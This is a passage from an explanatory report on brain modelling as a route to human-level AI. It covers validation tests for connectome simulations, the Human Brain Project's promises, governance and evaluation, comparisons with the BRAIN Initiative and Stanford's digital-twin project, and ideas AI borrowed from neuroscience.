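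In the demonstration, the connectome turned taste into a signal to feed and touch into a signal to groom. But Shiu and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that it could do this. Adding a body made their result easier to see without testing the brain model much further.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, was worried about such demonstrations before Eon's video appeared. Eon had approached her and her colleague John Tuthill in early 2025 about working together, but no collaboration followed. In December 2025 her team started building a deliberately absurd model, which it released about two weeks after Eon's announcement.

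Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a roundworm's wiring to a fly's simulated body. The worm's 302 neurons sent graded signals, and the number of synapses set the strength of each connection. The team never trained these connections. The fly's body had 148 sensors, which measured the angles of its legs and body and how fast they were changing. The team mixed these readings at random and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, ignoring what each neuron senses in a worm.

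At the other end, an artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's legs. The team trained only this network, using deep reinforcement learning, until the legs moved like those of real walking flies.

The simulated fly walked very realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between legs, even though its brain model came from a worm. A worm has no legs, and it has fewer neurons in total than a fly has motor neurons for its legs. So realistic walking does not show that a brain model is accurate, or even that it is based on the right animal.

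The experiment is less decisive about Eon's fly because it used a different body and a newly trained output network, whereas Eon says it used ready-made controllers and links set by hand. A reviewer for *eLife*, which published the paper with its reviews, pointed out that Eon had released no scientific paper or code, so Brunton's team had to refute something nobody had defined. But in both flies, most of the walking skill came from outside the brain model.

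Brunton and colleagues also wrote that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's wiring, since all the learning took place in the output network. They are probably right, but they did not test this. The same reviewer asked them to, and suggested shuffling the worm's connections as well. Two other reviewers wondered whether the worm's wiring had helped, because crawling and walking are both rhythmic. One of them suspected that a worm's brain would do worse at steering a fly by sight. The editors called the evidence for the basic claim solid but wanted more analysis.

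One reviewer also asked how the team could have discovered that its model was meaningless if it had not known from the start. A team that connected a fly's brain to a fly's body, with sensible wiring between them, would not know in advance whether its model was meaningless.

### Tests that are harder to pass

No single test would settle the matter, but several would catch mistakes that a video can't.

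| Test | What the team does | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out activity | Compares the model with recordings it did not use to build it | The model matches only the data its builders fitted |
| Unseen behaviour | Puts the model in a situation nobody tuned it for | Training or controllers supplied the behaviour |
| Perturbation | Silences or stimulates the same neurons in the model and in the animal | The activity is right but its causes are wrong |
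| Wrong network | Repeats the run with random, shuffled or another animal's wiring | The wiring makes no difference |
| Comparison between animals | Checks whether the model differs from an animal more than two animals differ from each other | A score looks good or bad for lack of a standard |

Shiu and colleagues had already run wrong-network and perturbation tests on the fly brain model in 2024, and it did well. Eon could shuffle the connections again with the body attached to see whether the fly still found and ate its food, but its post reports no such test. A perturbation test isn't possible for the digital sphinx, because a fly has no neurons that correspond to the worm's.

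The last test in the table, the NeuroAI Turing test (Stanford lecture slides, 2026), sets a standard for the others. Suppose that recordings from one mouse predict another mouse's activity with a correlation of 0.6. A model that also reaches 0.6 is as good a stand-in for the second mouse as the first mouse is, although 0.6 might look like a failure without that comparison.

The Carboncopies Foundation adds that a copy of a fly should have a real fly's internal compass, which tracks the fly's heading, and should change state as a real fly does. It also asks whether an upload carries an individual's memories, which matters for preserving a particular animal but not for building human-level AI.

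A model can also pass a test that its builders never planned. Hodžić's *Computational model discovers new types of neurons hidden in decade-old dataset* describes a model of the circuit linking the cortex to the striatum, a region that helps select actions and learn from feedback. Anand Pathak and Richard Granger of Dartmouth built the model without training it on recordings of neurons. While it learned to sort patterns of dots, some of its neurons kept predicting the wrong answer, and their signals grew stronger as the model improved. Earl Miller's team at MIT then looked again at recordings from macaques that had learned the same task nearly ten years earlier, and found neurons that behaved the same way.

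This is good evidence because nobody could have tuned the model to match a signal that nobody had noticed. But the evidence concerns only one circuit and one kind of task, and a different circuit might also produce such neurons.

### Neuroscience methods and a computer chip

These tests depend on methods that neuroscientists also use to study how the brain works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the same methods on the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and other early computers. Jonas says in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* that they chose the chip because people understand it at every level, which isn't true of anything in biology.

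Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Programmers had used this map to write a simulator accurate enough to run the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording treated the three games as the chip's behaviours.

The first analysis was of the chip's wiring. An algorithm that groups parts by their connections had found several apparent types of transistor, and some did correspond to jobs such as storing a bit. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not explain how the chip runs a program.

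Next they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. In 1,565 cases nothing changed, and in 1,560 cases none of the games started. Disabling any of the other 385 transistors stopped only some of the games. Each transistor helps to carry out a simple operation, such as adding two bits, that has nothing to do with any particular game. But a neuroscientist with similar results from a brain might announce the discovery of a "Donkey Kong transistor".

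Jonas and Kording also analysed the transistors' activity with methods designed for recordings from neurons, and found patterns that looked surprisingly like those in brains. But none of the methods revealed what computer science students learn about the chip, which is that it fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then moves numbers between small stores called registers and a circuit that does arithmetic.

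The journalist Ed Yong argues that the many differences between a brain and a chip should make the chip easier to understand, in an article partly reprinted by Genetic Literacy Project. He is answering the objection that a brain, unlike a chip, is noisy, has spare capacity, can reorganise itself after damage, and has a body. Jonas and Kording make the same point as Yong, because their chip has no randomness and far fewer parts than a human brain, and they could do any experiment they liked on it.

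This reply works well for size and noise but less well for specialisation. The chip is a general-purpose machine, and *Donkey Kong* differs from *Pitfall* because of its program, not because of any transistor. Flies have evolved neurons with particular jobs, such as MN9, so a search for a feeding neuron can succeed where a search for a Donkey Kong transistor can't. Jonas and Kording themselves mention single neurons in worms and flies whose loss clearly changes behaviour.

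Their study is also partly encouraging for brain modelling. The simulator worked without their analyses because its programmers had a complete map of the chip and knew exactly how a transistor behaves. Anyone who doubted the simulator could load another game and see whether it ran. Brain modellers know much less about the brain's parts and have no equally simple way to check a model.

### Spaun, a model that does tasks

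Large brain simulations have usually produced neural activity without performing tasks. *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith, 2012) described an exception called Spaun, a model of 2.5 million spiking neurons that receives images of digits and symbols and writes its responses with a simulated arm. A symbol selects one of eight tasks, which include copying a digit, remembering a list, counting, and completing a pattern of numbers.

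Spaun recognised 94% of handwritten digits it had not seen before, compared with about 98% for people. It scored 88% on problems modelled on one part of an intelligence test, close to the human average of 89%. That comparison covers only the 5 of the test's 36 problems that depend on working out one kind of rule.

These scores alone would not distinguish Spaun from ordinary software that can recognise digits and continue a pattern. Its mistakes are more informative, because it remembered the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. People do the same, but there is no reason to expect this of ordinary software. Eliasmith and his colleagues generated 40 versions of the model with different random neurons, and 17 of 22 average scores from human volunteers fell within the range those versions predicted.

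According to SciTechDaily, the team also ran a perturbation test in which it removed Spaun's neurons at the rate people lose them with age and saw a similar mental decline.

But the team had designed Spaun to do these tasks. They divided the model into systems for seeing, remembering, choosing and moving, then calculated most of the connection strengths directly instead of letting the model learn them. Only one task changed any connections, a game in which Spaun had to learn which of three choices brought the most reward. So Spaun supports a theory of how brain regions might cooperate, but it doesn't show that intelligence emerges from copying a brain. It could not learn completely new tasks, and a computer took hours to simulate one second of its activity.

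### Whether predicting the brain explains it

Recent models are designed for the first test in the table, predicting brain activity they were not trained on. Their builders borrow from language models, which learn from vast amounts of unlabelled text, as *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) explains. These "foundation models" learn from recordings of many brains instead of text.

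Meta released a prominent brain model, TRIBE v2, in March 2026. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) reports that it was trained on over 1,000 hours of fMRI scans from 720 people. The model predicts how a brain will respond to video, sound and language, even for people whose scans it has never seen, and is several times more accurate than older methods. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls it a "digital twin of human neural activity" that will let scientists test theories without human volunteers.

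According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that such models will keep improving with more data. In November 2026, Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* argues that patterns of activity shared across populations of neurons describe much of what a brain does, and that researchers can recover the same patterns from different sets of neurons and different individuals. A model trained on many animals can learn what they have in common, and scientists can then study those patterns through the model.

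Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory has shown how a model that predicts neurons' responses can lead to an explanation of them. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (2026), he and his colleagues recorded from the visual cortex of macaques and trained large networks that predicted the neurons' responses over 30% better than competing models. They then shrank the result to about a thousandth of its size, small enough to examine piece by piece. The small model's units first detected edges and colours and then combined them in different ways, and some responded especially to dots. This gave the team a specific account of how certain macaque neurons could come to do the same.

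Sceptics reply that a good prediction can come from the wrong mechanism. Even language models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex while a person listens to speech. In The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Mariya Toneva argues that a high prediction score is rarely enough to explain why a model resembles the brain. Her team changes parts of a language model to find out which ones the prediction depends on.

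Researchers usually test a brain model by checking how well it predicts brain activity. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar at York University in Canada looked for mismatches by reversing the test, reasoning that if a model works like a brain, brain activity should also predict what happens inside the model. They used 1,320 images of things such as bears, faces and cars, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). *Reverse Predictivity* (2025) reports that the best image-recognition networks explained about half the variation in the responses of neurons in a macaque's visual cortex. The same neurons were much worse at predicting many of the networks' internal features, according to WAM's *Study finds AI processes visual information differently from human brain* (2026).

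The networks therefore seem to rely partly on features that the monkeys' neurons do not use. The result isn't conclusive, because electrodes record only a sample of neurons, and unrecorded neurons might carry some of the missing features. But the usual one-way score would not have revealed the mismatch.

Brunton objects that a brain affects the world only through a body, which in turn changes what the brain senses. In her essay in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), she argues that models need this feedback, along with realistic body mechanics and separate parts that researchers can build from different data. CATNIP Lab's *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* similarly argues that predicting a series of recordings does not explain how behaviour arises from the loop between brain, body and surroundings. But the digital sphinx showed that adding a body also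 gives a model new ways to produce realistic behaviour for the wrong reasons.

The two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests. Cowley's work began with prediction but went further, and the sceptics' methods require models that predict well enough to be worth analysing. A more basic limitation for human-level AI is that a model such as TRIBE v2 can estimate what a scanner would show while someone reads a question, but does not answer the question.

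## How large brain projects were promised, funded and judged

Small teams did most of the work described so far, usually taking on one step each, such as mapping or recording. Henry Markram wanted a single organisation to take on all the steps at once. He founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, and its plan became the core of the Human Brain Project (HBP), which ran from 2013 to 2023 with European Union funding. Neither project simulated a human brain. People still disagree about whether to blame the managers, the funders or the state of the science, and about whether the HBP failed at all.

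### Blue Brain and the ten-year promise

Markram made his name as an experimenter. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong—and How to Fix It* credits him with being the first, in 1994, to record from two living neurons at the same time, which let him study how the synapses between them strengthened or weakened. He became frustrated that neuroscientists were publishing tens of thousands of studies a year without getting much closer to understanding the brain or treating its disorders. He also had a personal reason to want a simulation, because his son has autism. Markram said he wished he could step inside a model of his son's brain and see the world as his son did.

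Blue Brain was based at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), and IBM contributed a supercomputer. Markram's method was designed to avoid having to measure everything:

1. Experimenters record from a sample of neurons in slices of rat cortex, stain them, and sort them into types by shape and firing pattern.
2. A program fills a virtual block of tissue with model neurons, putting each type in the right layer and in the right proportion.
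3. The program connects neurons whose branches come close together and then thins out the connections, as described earlier.
4. If nobody has measured how a certain kind of connection behaves, the program gives it values taken from similar kinds.
5. The team runs the model and compares it with experiments it did not use to build it. A mismatch suggests that some of the data or rules are wrong.

The fourth step has to fill large gaps in the experimental data. Blue Brain sorted its neurons into 55 types by shape and layer, which gives 55 × 55 = 3,025 possible kinds of connection. Experimenters had measured only a small fraction of them.

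In October 2015, Markram and more than 80 colleagues published the main result in *Cell*, a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of cortex from young rats. It had about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Changing the simulated calcium level switched the network between synchronous and irregular firing. The model also reproduced several laboratory findings without further tuning, which is good evidence that some features of cortex follow from general rules about how its parts fit together.

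Whether the model needed so much detail was less clear. Christof Koch and Michael Buice of the Allen Institute, who discussed the paper in the same journal, suggested that modellers should add a mechanism only if a trained observer could see its effect on the results. Much simpler networks can also produce waves of activity like those in the Blue Brain model. Because most of the data came from slices of tissue in a dish, the team had no behaviour to compare the model with. The model had no senses or body and performed no task.

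In a 2009 talk, six years before this paper, Markram had promised to simulate a human brain within ten years. Blue Brain was then working with about 10,000 neurons, so the simulation would have had to double in size about every five months to reach 86 billion. He suggested in the talk that the finished model might even be conscious, and he told the audience that in ten years his team would send a hologram to talk to them. A simulated brain that could give a talk would be close to human-level AI. Elsewhere he suggested that the model would also speed up drug discovery, replace some animal experiments and lead to robots with cognitive skills.

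### The Human Brain Project, from award to EBRAINS

In 2009 the European Commission, the EU's executive, was planning a competition for "flagship" research projects that would each get at least €1 billion. Officials worried that Europe was falling behind the United States in computing, so the competition was partly industrial policy. A jury of 25 experts chose two winners from six finalists. The Commission kept the jurors' names secret even after the decision. According to Scientific American, at least one was a neuroscientist and the rest came from other fields.

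The HBP won in January 2013, along with a project on graphene. The HBP proposed to build computing infrastructure for brain research "and ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". During the first year, Markram said the HBP would be able to simulate a human brain at the level of cells within a decade, which in effect moved his deadline from 2019 to 2023.

The HBP received €607 million rather than the full €1 billion, and €406 million of that came from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. Member states were supposed to provide much of the rest of the budget, but few had committed any money by 2015. The total was still large for neuroscience, but the HBP eventually involved 155 institutions, so the average was less than €4 million each over ten years.

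In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut a large part of the HBP's cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce abilities such as perception and memory. Eighteen laboratories left as a result. The cut was odd for a project that hoped to reproduce the brain's abilities, because cognitive neuroscientists could have said what a working model should be able to do.

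More than 150 scientists signed an open letter to the Commission in July 2014, and over 800 eventually added their names. They called the HBP badly run and partly off course scientifically, and threatened to boycott it. Many neuroscientists also argued that copying the brain's hardware would explain thought no better than copying a computer atom by atom would explain its software. This is a weak objection to building AI by brain modelling, because an exact copy of a computer would run the same software. But Markram planned a statistical reconstruction, and a computer rebuilt from the average wiring of many computers probably wouldn't run any software.

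That September, the HBP's board of directors set up a mediation process with a committee of 27 members from inside and outside the project. In its March 2015 report, the committee sided with the critics on almost every point, though two members dissented. Markram and two other scientists had controlled the board that divided the money among the 112 institutions then in the project, and some of that money went to their own projects. Markram also sat on every advisory board he reported to. The committee told the HBP to narrow its goals to those it could reach in the time available, bring back cognitive neuroscience, open some of its budget to outsiders, and describe its aims to the public more accurately.

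The board had already voted in February 2015 to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger group, so Markram lost his place in the leadership. Every team, including his, would have to reapply for funding every two years. Katrin Amunts, a neuroscientist at Jülich who makes brain atlases, became scientific director in 2016.

Under the new leadership, the HBP concentrated on tools for other researchers. In 2016 it opened six mostly separate platforms for work such as brain simulation and neurorobotics. It later combined them into EBRAINS, an online service that offers brain data, atlases, simulation software and access to supercomputers. In March 2023, six months before the HBP ended, the Commission turned down a request for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running. It then reopened the competition, and in January 2024 it granted EBRAINS the same amount to run until 2026.

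The Swiss government funded Blue Brain separately, and EPFL closed it at the end of 2024, just over a year after the HBP ended. By then its researchers had built the model of 4.2 million neurons described earlier, but not a working simulation of a whole mouse brain, let alone a human one. The models and software passed to the Open Brain Institute, a non-profit that Markram helped to found, which lets other scientists run them.

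### Did the project succeed?

On 19 September 2024, the Commission published its official evaluation of the HBP, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024). The Commission had asked five experts in neuroscience and related fields to judge the project's achievements and how it was run, and to compare its results with its own objectives and the general aims of the flagship programme.

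Pipa and colleagues judge the HBP very favourably, crediting it with more than 3,000 publications, 12 new companies and a "transformative impact" on several fields. They particularly praise an atlas of the human brain with over 200 maps of its regions. The atlas is based on many people's brains, so it can show how much a region's position varies from person to person. They also praise progress in neuromorphic computing, including work on the University of Manchester's SpiNNaker computer.

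The HBP's best example of medical progress was a method for planning epilepsy surgery. Researchers combine a patient's brain scans with a computer model to estimate where seizures start, so that surgeons can decide what to remove. A trial with 356 patients in France was testing whether this makes surgery more successful, and the panel was still waiting for the results in July 2024. The model represents the average activity of the neurons in each brain region instead of simulating them individually, so it did not depend on the detailed approach that Markram had promised.

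All five panel members had taken part in the Commission's regular reviews of the HBP, so they knew it well but were not complete outsiders. Their evidence included the HBP's own reports and interviews with people in the consortium, including Amunts. When EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* announced the findings, Amunts said she was glad that the HBP's success was being recognised "from the outside". Pipa and colleagues also make some careless errors. They describe the whole €607 million as EU funding and date the mediation report to March 2014, before the open letter that led to it.

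Some of the favourable figures are also weak evidence. The HBP exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, but it had set those targets itself. EBRAINS counted 8,475 returning users, but the panel warns that the usage figures may be biased because they do not separate people and institutions that logged in only once from the rest.

The panel did report failures. Few hospitals and researchers used a platform for sharing medical data. The work on brain-inspired AI was "quite fragmented", had little direct effect on the applications the HBP had hoped for, and had brought few products to EBRAINS. Models that connect cells to behaviour were still at an early stage. Pipa and colleagues also note that the original proposal did not mention AI, which the HBP added later.

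Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist at the French research agency CNRS and a member of the Human Brain Project (HBP), told *Nature* in 2023 that its results were "fragmented and mosaic-like". He could see only "bits of the brain", not a new account of how the whole brain works. Fred Wolf, a physicist at the University of Göttingen who signed the open letter and left the HBP, said he would have expected a conceptual breakthrough after ten years. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who was never a member, thought the HBP had lacked a list of reasonable questions to answer.

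Markram replied that controversy naturally follows when science takes a new direction. He blamed the revolt partly on a dispute over how to divide the money, and partly on neuroscientists who "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

These people were judging the HBP by different goals, and it had promised to pursue nearly all of them.

| Goal | Who judged the HBP by it | Result |
|---|---|---|
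| Simulate a human brain cell by cell within a decade | Many of the original critics | Not reached |
| Explain how the brain's levels work together | Frégnac | Some parts, no overall account |
| Build shared tools and data for researchers | The Commission's panel | Reached, with funding until 2026 |
| Change how neuroscientists work | Markram, and the panel in part | More digital modelling, but no agreement on Markram's method |

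The panel took the HBP's specific objective to be building infrastructure, and by that standard its praise is mostly fair. But infrastructure was only the first half of the goal in the proposal. The panel quoted the second half, about emulating the brain's capabilities, but gave no separate verdict on it. Frégnac is right that good tools are not the same as understanding. Markram's reply is the least convincing, because the mediators found conflicts of interest, and a scientist can lead work in a new direction without helping to decide his own funding. But he has a point about the goal, because he told an interviewer as early as 2011 that he was building a facility for making brain models, and EBRAINS is roughly that.

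The first and second goals matter most for human-level AI, and the HBP reached neither. Better atlases and easier access to supercomputers help researchers with some of the steps, but they do not provide the missing measurements or learning rules.

### Why the largest promise won the money

Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge who was not part of the Human Brain Project, doubts that it would have won its funding "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal attached to it". His claim can't be tested, but people who saw the competition from the inside describe the same pressure to set ambitious goals.

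Christoph Ebell, who became the HBP's executive director, described a feedback loop to Scientific American. He said people in meetings would ask for a proposal to sound more exciting, someone would promise more, and everyone, including the scientists, would repeat the new version. The size of the budget strengthened this loop, because steady progress on recording methods isn't enough to justify spending a billion euros.

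A funder can end up with an exaggerated promise even if nobody lies. Suppose six projects would be equally useful, but some teams underestimate how useful theirs would be and others overestimate it. If the funder picks the project with the highest estimate, it picks the team that overestimated the most. Experts in the field might notice the mistake, but most of the flagship jurors were from other fields.

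The sociology of expectations studies how promises change what people do, whether or not the promises turn out to be accurate. Harro van Lente, a Dutch researcher who helped found the field in the 1990s, described a cycle in which a promise becomes a requirement. A scientist says a technology could do something, a funder sets aside money for it, and other researchers organise their work around it. By then the scientist has to deliver, and anyone who lowers the goal seems to be breaking an agreement.

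The HBP followed this pattern closely. A claim Markram made on stage in 2009 became part of the case for a billion-euro programme, and hundreds of scientists who had not designed the programme then depended on it. The mediators told the HBP to aim lower and warned that it had raised "unrealistic expectations" and so lost scientific credibility. Jorge Mejias, a neuroscientist in Amsterdam who joined in 2019, said the scepticism persisted for years.

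Another idea from this research helps explain why funders believed the promise when many neuroscientists did not. In a 1990 book on missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a "certainty trough". People who produce the technical knowledge know its weak points, and people committed to a rival approach distrust it. Those in between, who support or manage a programme without doing the technical work, often have the fewest doubts. Commission officials were in that position. Markram fits the theory poorly, because he produced the knowledge himself and was still more confident than most of his colleagues.

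The sociology of expectations explains how promises attract money better than why they fail. The graphene project won the same competition as the Human Brain Project, under the same pressure to exaggerate, but avoided a comparable revolt. It was less centralised and had the easier task of finding uses for a known material. With only two winners, we can't tell how much each of these differences contributed.

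### The BRAIN Initiative's promise of tools

The United States started its own large programme in April 2013, when President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative. It met similar doubts at first, as many American neuroscientists thought it was badly planned and would take money from other research. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest public funder of medical research, asked a panel of 15 brain researchers to work out the goals. The panel spent about a year on this and held public workshops.

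The resulting plan was to develop better tools for measuring, recording and stimulating the brain. It did not include simulating a brain by a particular date. Many teams competed for grants through ordinary peer review, so one person's theory did not decide where the money went. John Ngai, the initiative's director, said in 2023 that large science projects need not be moonshots, "especially when the steps toward major goals are uncertain".

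A promise to build tools is easier to keep than a promise to simulate a brain, because each tool can succeed alone. A better microscope is useful even if nobody ever simulates a brain, but half of a simulated brain may do nothing. The American approach also included funding for some of the missing measurements, through projects such as MICrONS, which mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

The BRAIN Initiative still needed publicity. Obama called it "the next great American project", and Thomas Insel, who then ran one of the agencies organising it, said that members of Congress always wanted to hear about a new idea. The initiative made a modest promise with no impossible deadline, but its NIH funding still fell from about $680 million in 2023 to about $402 million in 2024. Cuts like this give scientists another reason to exaggerate next time.

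The comparison suggests that consulting researchers and promising less can prevent a revolt. The BRAIN Initiative never tried to build a simulated human brain, so the comparison is not evidence that American management would have produced one.

### Would better management have produced a brain?

Better-run projects have not come much closer to modelling a brain than the HBP did, which suggests that its managers were not the main cause of its failure. OpenWorm was an open collaboration that aimed to model 302 neurons, and it still lacked the data it needed. MICrONS had a clear plan and a $100 million commitment, and it mapped about 0.2% of a mouse brain.

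The Allen Institute's simulation of a mouse cortex is the fairest comparison with Markram's work, because it used a similar method but came from a different organisation. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports that the institute supplied biological data from its databases of cell types and connections, while Japanese researchers helped to run the model on the Fugaku supercomputer. The model covers 86 connected regions, but its wiring was statistical and it ran slower than real time. It fell far short of what Markram had promised for 2019, even though it ran on a faster computer than he could have had and nobody has reported a public quarrel over the collaboration.

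Missing data was a bigger obstacle than money. Wellcome estimated in 2023 that mapping a mouse brain would cost at least $7 billion, several times the HBP's full promised budget. Markram planned to avoid that expense by using rules to fill gaps in the data. But a rule can't supply the strength of a particular synapse or the effect of a neuromodulator that nobody has measured. In a 2026 review described by The Brighter Side of News, Zhang and colleagues grade brain models by the data behind them. By that standard, a larger computer or a better board of directors would have added little to the HBP's human brain model.

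A simulated human brain by 2019 or 2023 was almost certainly out of reach under any management, though that does not mean it is impossible. The Human Brain Project's managers were still at fault, because poor management kept the project from achieving things it could have. It lost 18 laboratories in a dispute and a good deal of trust, and its platforms started out with few links between them. A project with the same money and narrower goals might have produced a matched set of recordings, wiring and molecular data for a small animal, which modellers still lack.

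Both explanations lead back to the choice of goal. Neuroscientists had said before the award that Markram's goal was unrealistic, but the Commission's procedure gave their objections little weight. Once the HBP had won, its managers had to organise hundreds of people around a goal that few of them believed in. This probably made some of the later conflict over money and direction unavoidable.

### Stanford's digital twin

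On 2 November 2026, Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced a new attempt to model the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain recordings from roughly 100 people over five years. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary are funding the project, with additional money from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai. Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

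"Digital twin" here means something much less ambitious than Markram's simulation. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute has used the term for a model of a mouse's visual cortex by Andreas Tolias, a MICrONS leader now at Stanford. In the institute's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, the host explains that Tolias trained the model on recordings from mice watching action films, using the kind of algorithm that powers language models. The model predicts neural activity without copying the brain's wiring.

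According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the human version will combine two ways of measuring brain activity from outside the head. A powerful MRI scanner locates activity to within about a millimetre, but it measures blood flow, which changes slowly. Wearable magnetic sensors track activity from one millisecond to the next but locate it less precisely. The team will record with one method and then the other. In the first of ten planned sets of experiments, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, answer questions from memory and describe what they experienced.

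The project would collect about 140 hours of data from each person, far more than the average of about an hour and a half of scans per person that Meta's TRIBE v2 used. With that much data, the team should be able to study how individuals differ, which matters for the project's medical aims. *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reports that the project is meant to speed up the detection and treatment of brain disorders. Human-level AI is not among its stated goals.

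The institute calls its boldest scientific claim the super-resolution hypothesis. The team proposes that a model forced to match both kinds of recording, as well as people's behaviour, will reveal brain activity in finer detail than either method can measure. They expect the detail to rival that of recordings from electrodes inside the brain.

This may work for patterns shared by large groups of neurons, where one method can fill in what the other misses, but it is much less likely to work for single cells. The cubic millimetre of human cortex mapped in 2024 contained about 16,000 neurons, and countless combinations of activity in those neurons would produce the same recordings outside the head. The model could produce a plausible combination, but more recordings of the same kind would not show whether it was correct. The team could test the hypothesis directly by comparing the model's predictions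 with recordings from patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

The Transmitter reports that questions remain about whether the project is feasible and how useful it will be to science. The plan includes some safeguards that Markram's promise lacked. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute says it will test the model on conditions it was not trained on and on other groups' data, compare it with simpler models, and release its data and code to researchers. Outsiders will therefore be able to check its predictions, but they will find it harder to judge whether the results were worth the cost unless Stanford says how much it is spending.

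## How AI advanced without a model of the brain

During the ten years of the Human Brain Project, engineers went from building programs that label photographs to building chatbots that write essays and working software, using artificial neural networks that nobody had designed to match a brain. Some of the ideas behind these networks came from brain science, and supporters of the brain-based approach often cite past borrowings as evidence that more will follow.

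Engineers based some AI methods on findings about brains or animals. These are easy to confuse with methods that engineers invented for their own reasons, before neuroscientists found something similar in the brain.

### What engineers took from brain science

*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) is the best-known case that neuroscience mattered. Hassabis, Kumaran and two colleagues wrote it while working at DeepMind, the AI company that Demis Hassabis co-founded. They argue that very few of the vast number of possible designs for an intelligent machine would work, so it makes sense to study the one example known to exist. For an engineer, they wrote, "what works is ultimately all that matters". They wanted to use the brain's algorithms and general organisation rather than copy its circuits, and they contrasted this with the Blue Brain Project's approach.

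AI's clearest borrowing from the study of the brain is the network itself. McCulloch, Pitts and Rosenblatt were trying to describe real neurons, and today's networks still consist of units much like theirs. Hassabis and colleagues credit a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists in the 1980s with first seeing what backpropagation might mean for understanding intelligence. That group also represented a word as a pattern of activity across many units, instead of giving each word its own unit. Language models still do this.

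Convolution, which transformed image recognition in the 2010s, can also be traced to brain research. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that certain cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to light in one small part of the cat's view. Kunihiko Fukushima used their findings in 1980 to design a network in which layers of simple detectors feed layers that respond to more complex shapes. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits.

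In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman (2024) went back to the original cat data and found that engineers had ignored much of it. The detectors in a layer of a convolutional network are identical copies applied to different parts of the image, but the cat's cells differed in the shape and size of the areas they responded to. These areas ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across, and many cells responded to only one eye.

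This unrealistic assumption is a large part of why the method works, and a more faithful model of the cat's cortex would probably have been worse at reading digits. A detector that looks at a patch of 5 × 5 pixels has 25 weights, and covering every position in an image of 100 × 100 pixels takes 96 × 96 = 9,216 copies of it. The network would have to learn 230,400 weights if each copy had its own, but only 25 if all the copies share them. Sharing also means that anything the network learns in one corner of the image applies everywhere else.

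### Rewards, dopamine and replay

One of the main methods of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) is temporal-difference learning, which came from work by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto in the 1980s. With this method, a program corrects each prediction as soon as it has a better one, without waiting for the final result:

error = reward now + *γ* × predicted value of the next situation − predicted value of the current situation

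The number *γ*, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a dog has learned that a light means food, so the light has a predicted value of 1. A trainer now rings a bell before the light and gives no food. With *γ* set to 1 for simplicity, the error when the light follows the bell is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the predicted value of the bell rises, even though food has never followed it. Real animals also learn this way, and Hassabis and colleagues cite this effect as a particular influence on the method.

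Gershman thinks research on animal learning had only a weak influence on temporal-difference learning. Sutton and Barto published models of animal learning in 1981 and 1990, based on largely the same experiments, but only the later model used temporal-difference learning. If the animal data had pointed clearly to the algorithm, he argues, Sutton and Barto would have found it by 1981. They found it by working out the structure of the engineering problem. His argument shows that the data were not enough by themselves, though they may still have helped.

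The link to dopamine came afterwards, in 1997, when Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like the error in the equation. The neurons fire at an unexpected reward, then at a signal that predicts the reward, and they fire less when an expected reward does not arrive. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* (2026) treats this as a convergence of engineering and biology, and notes that reinforcement learning also has deep roots in control theory.

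Engineers later gave neuroscientists another idea about dopamine. In 2017 a DeepMind team found that programs learned better if they predicted the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average. A study involving Naoshige Uchida's laboratory, which studies dopamine in mice, later found evidence of the same method in the brain, with some dopamine neurons signalling more optimistic predictions than others (Harvard Gazette, 2020). *NeuroAI and Beyond* lists this among ideas that neuroscience inspired, but the algorithm was developed before the evidence was found in the brain.

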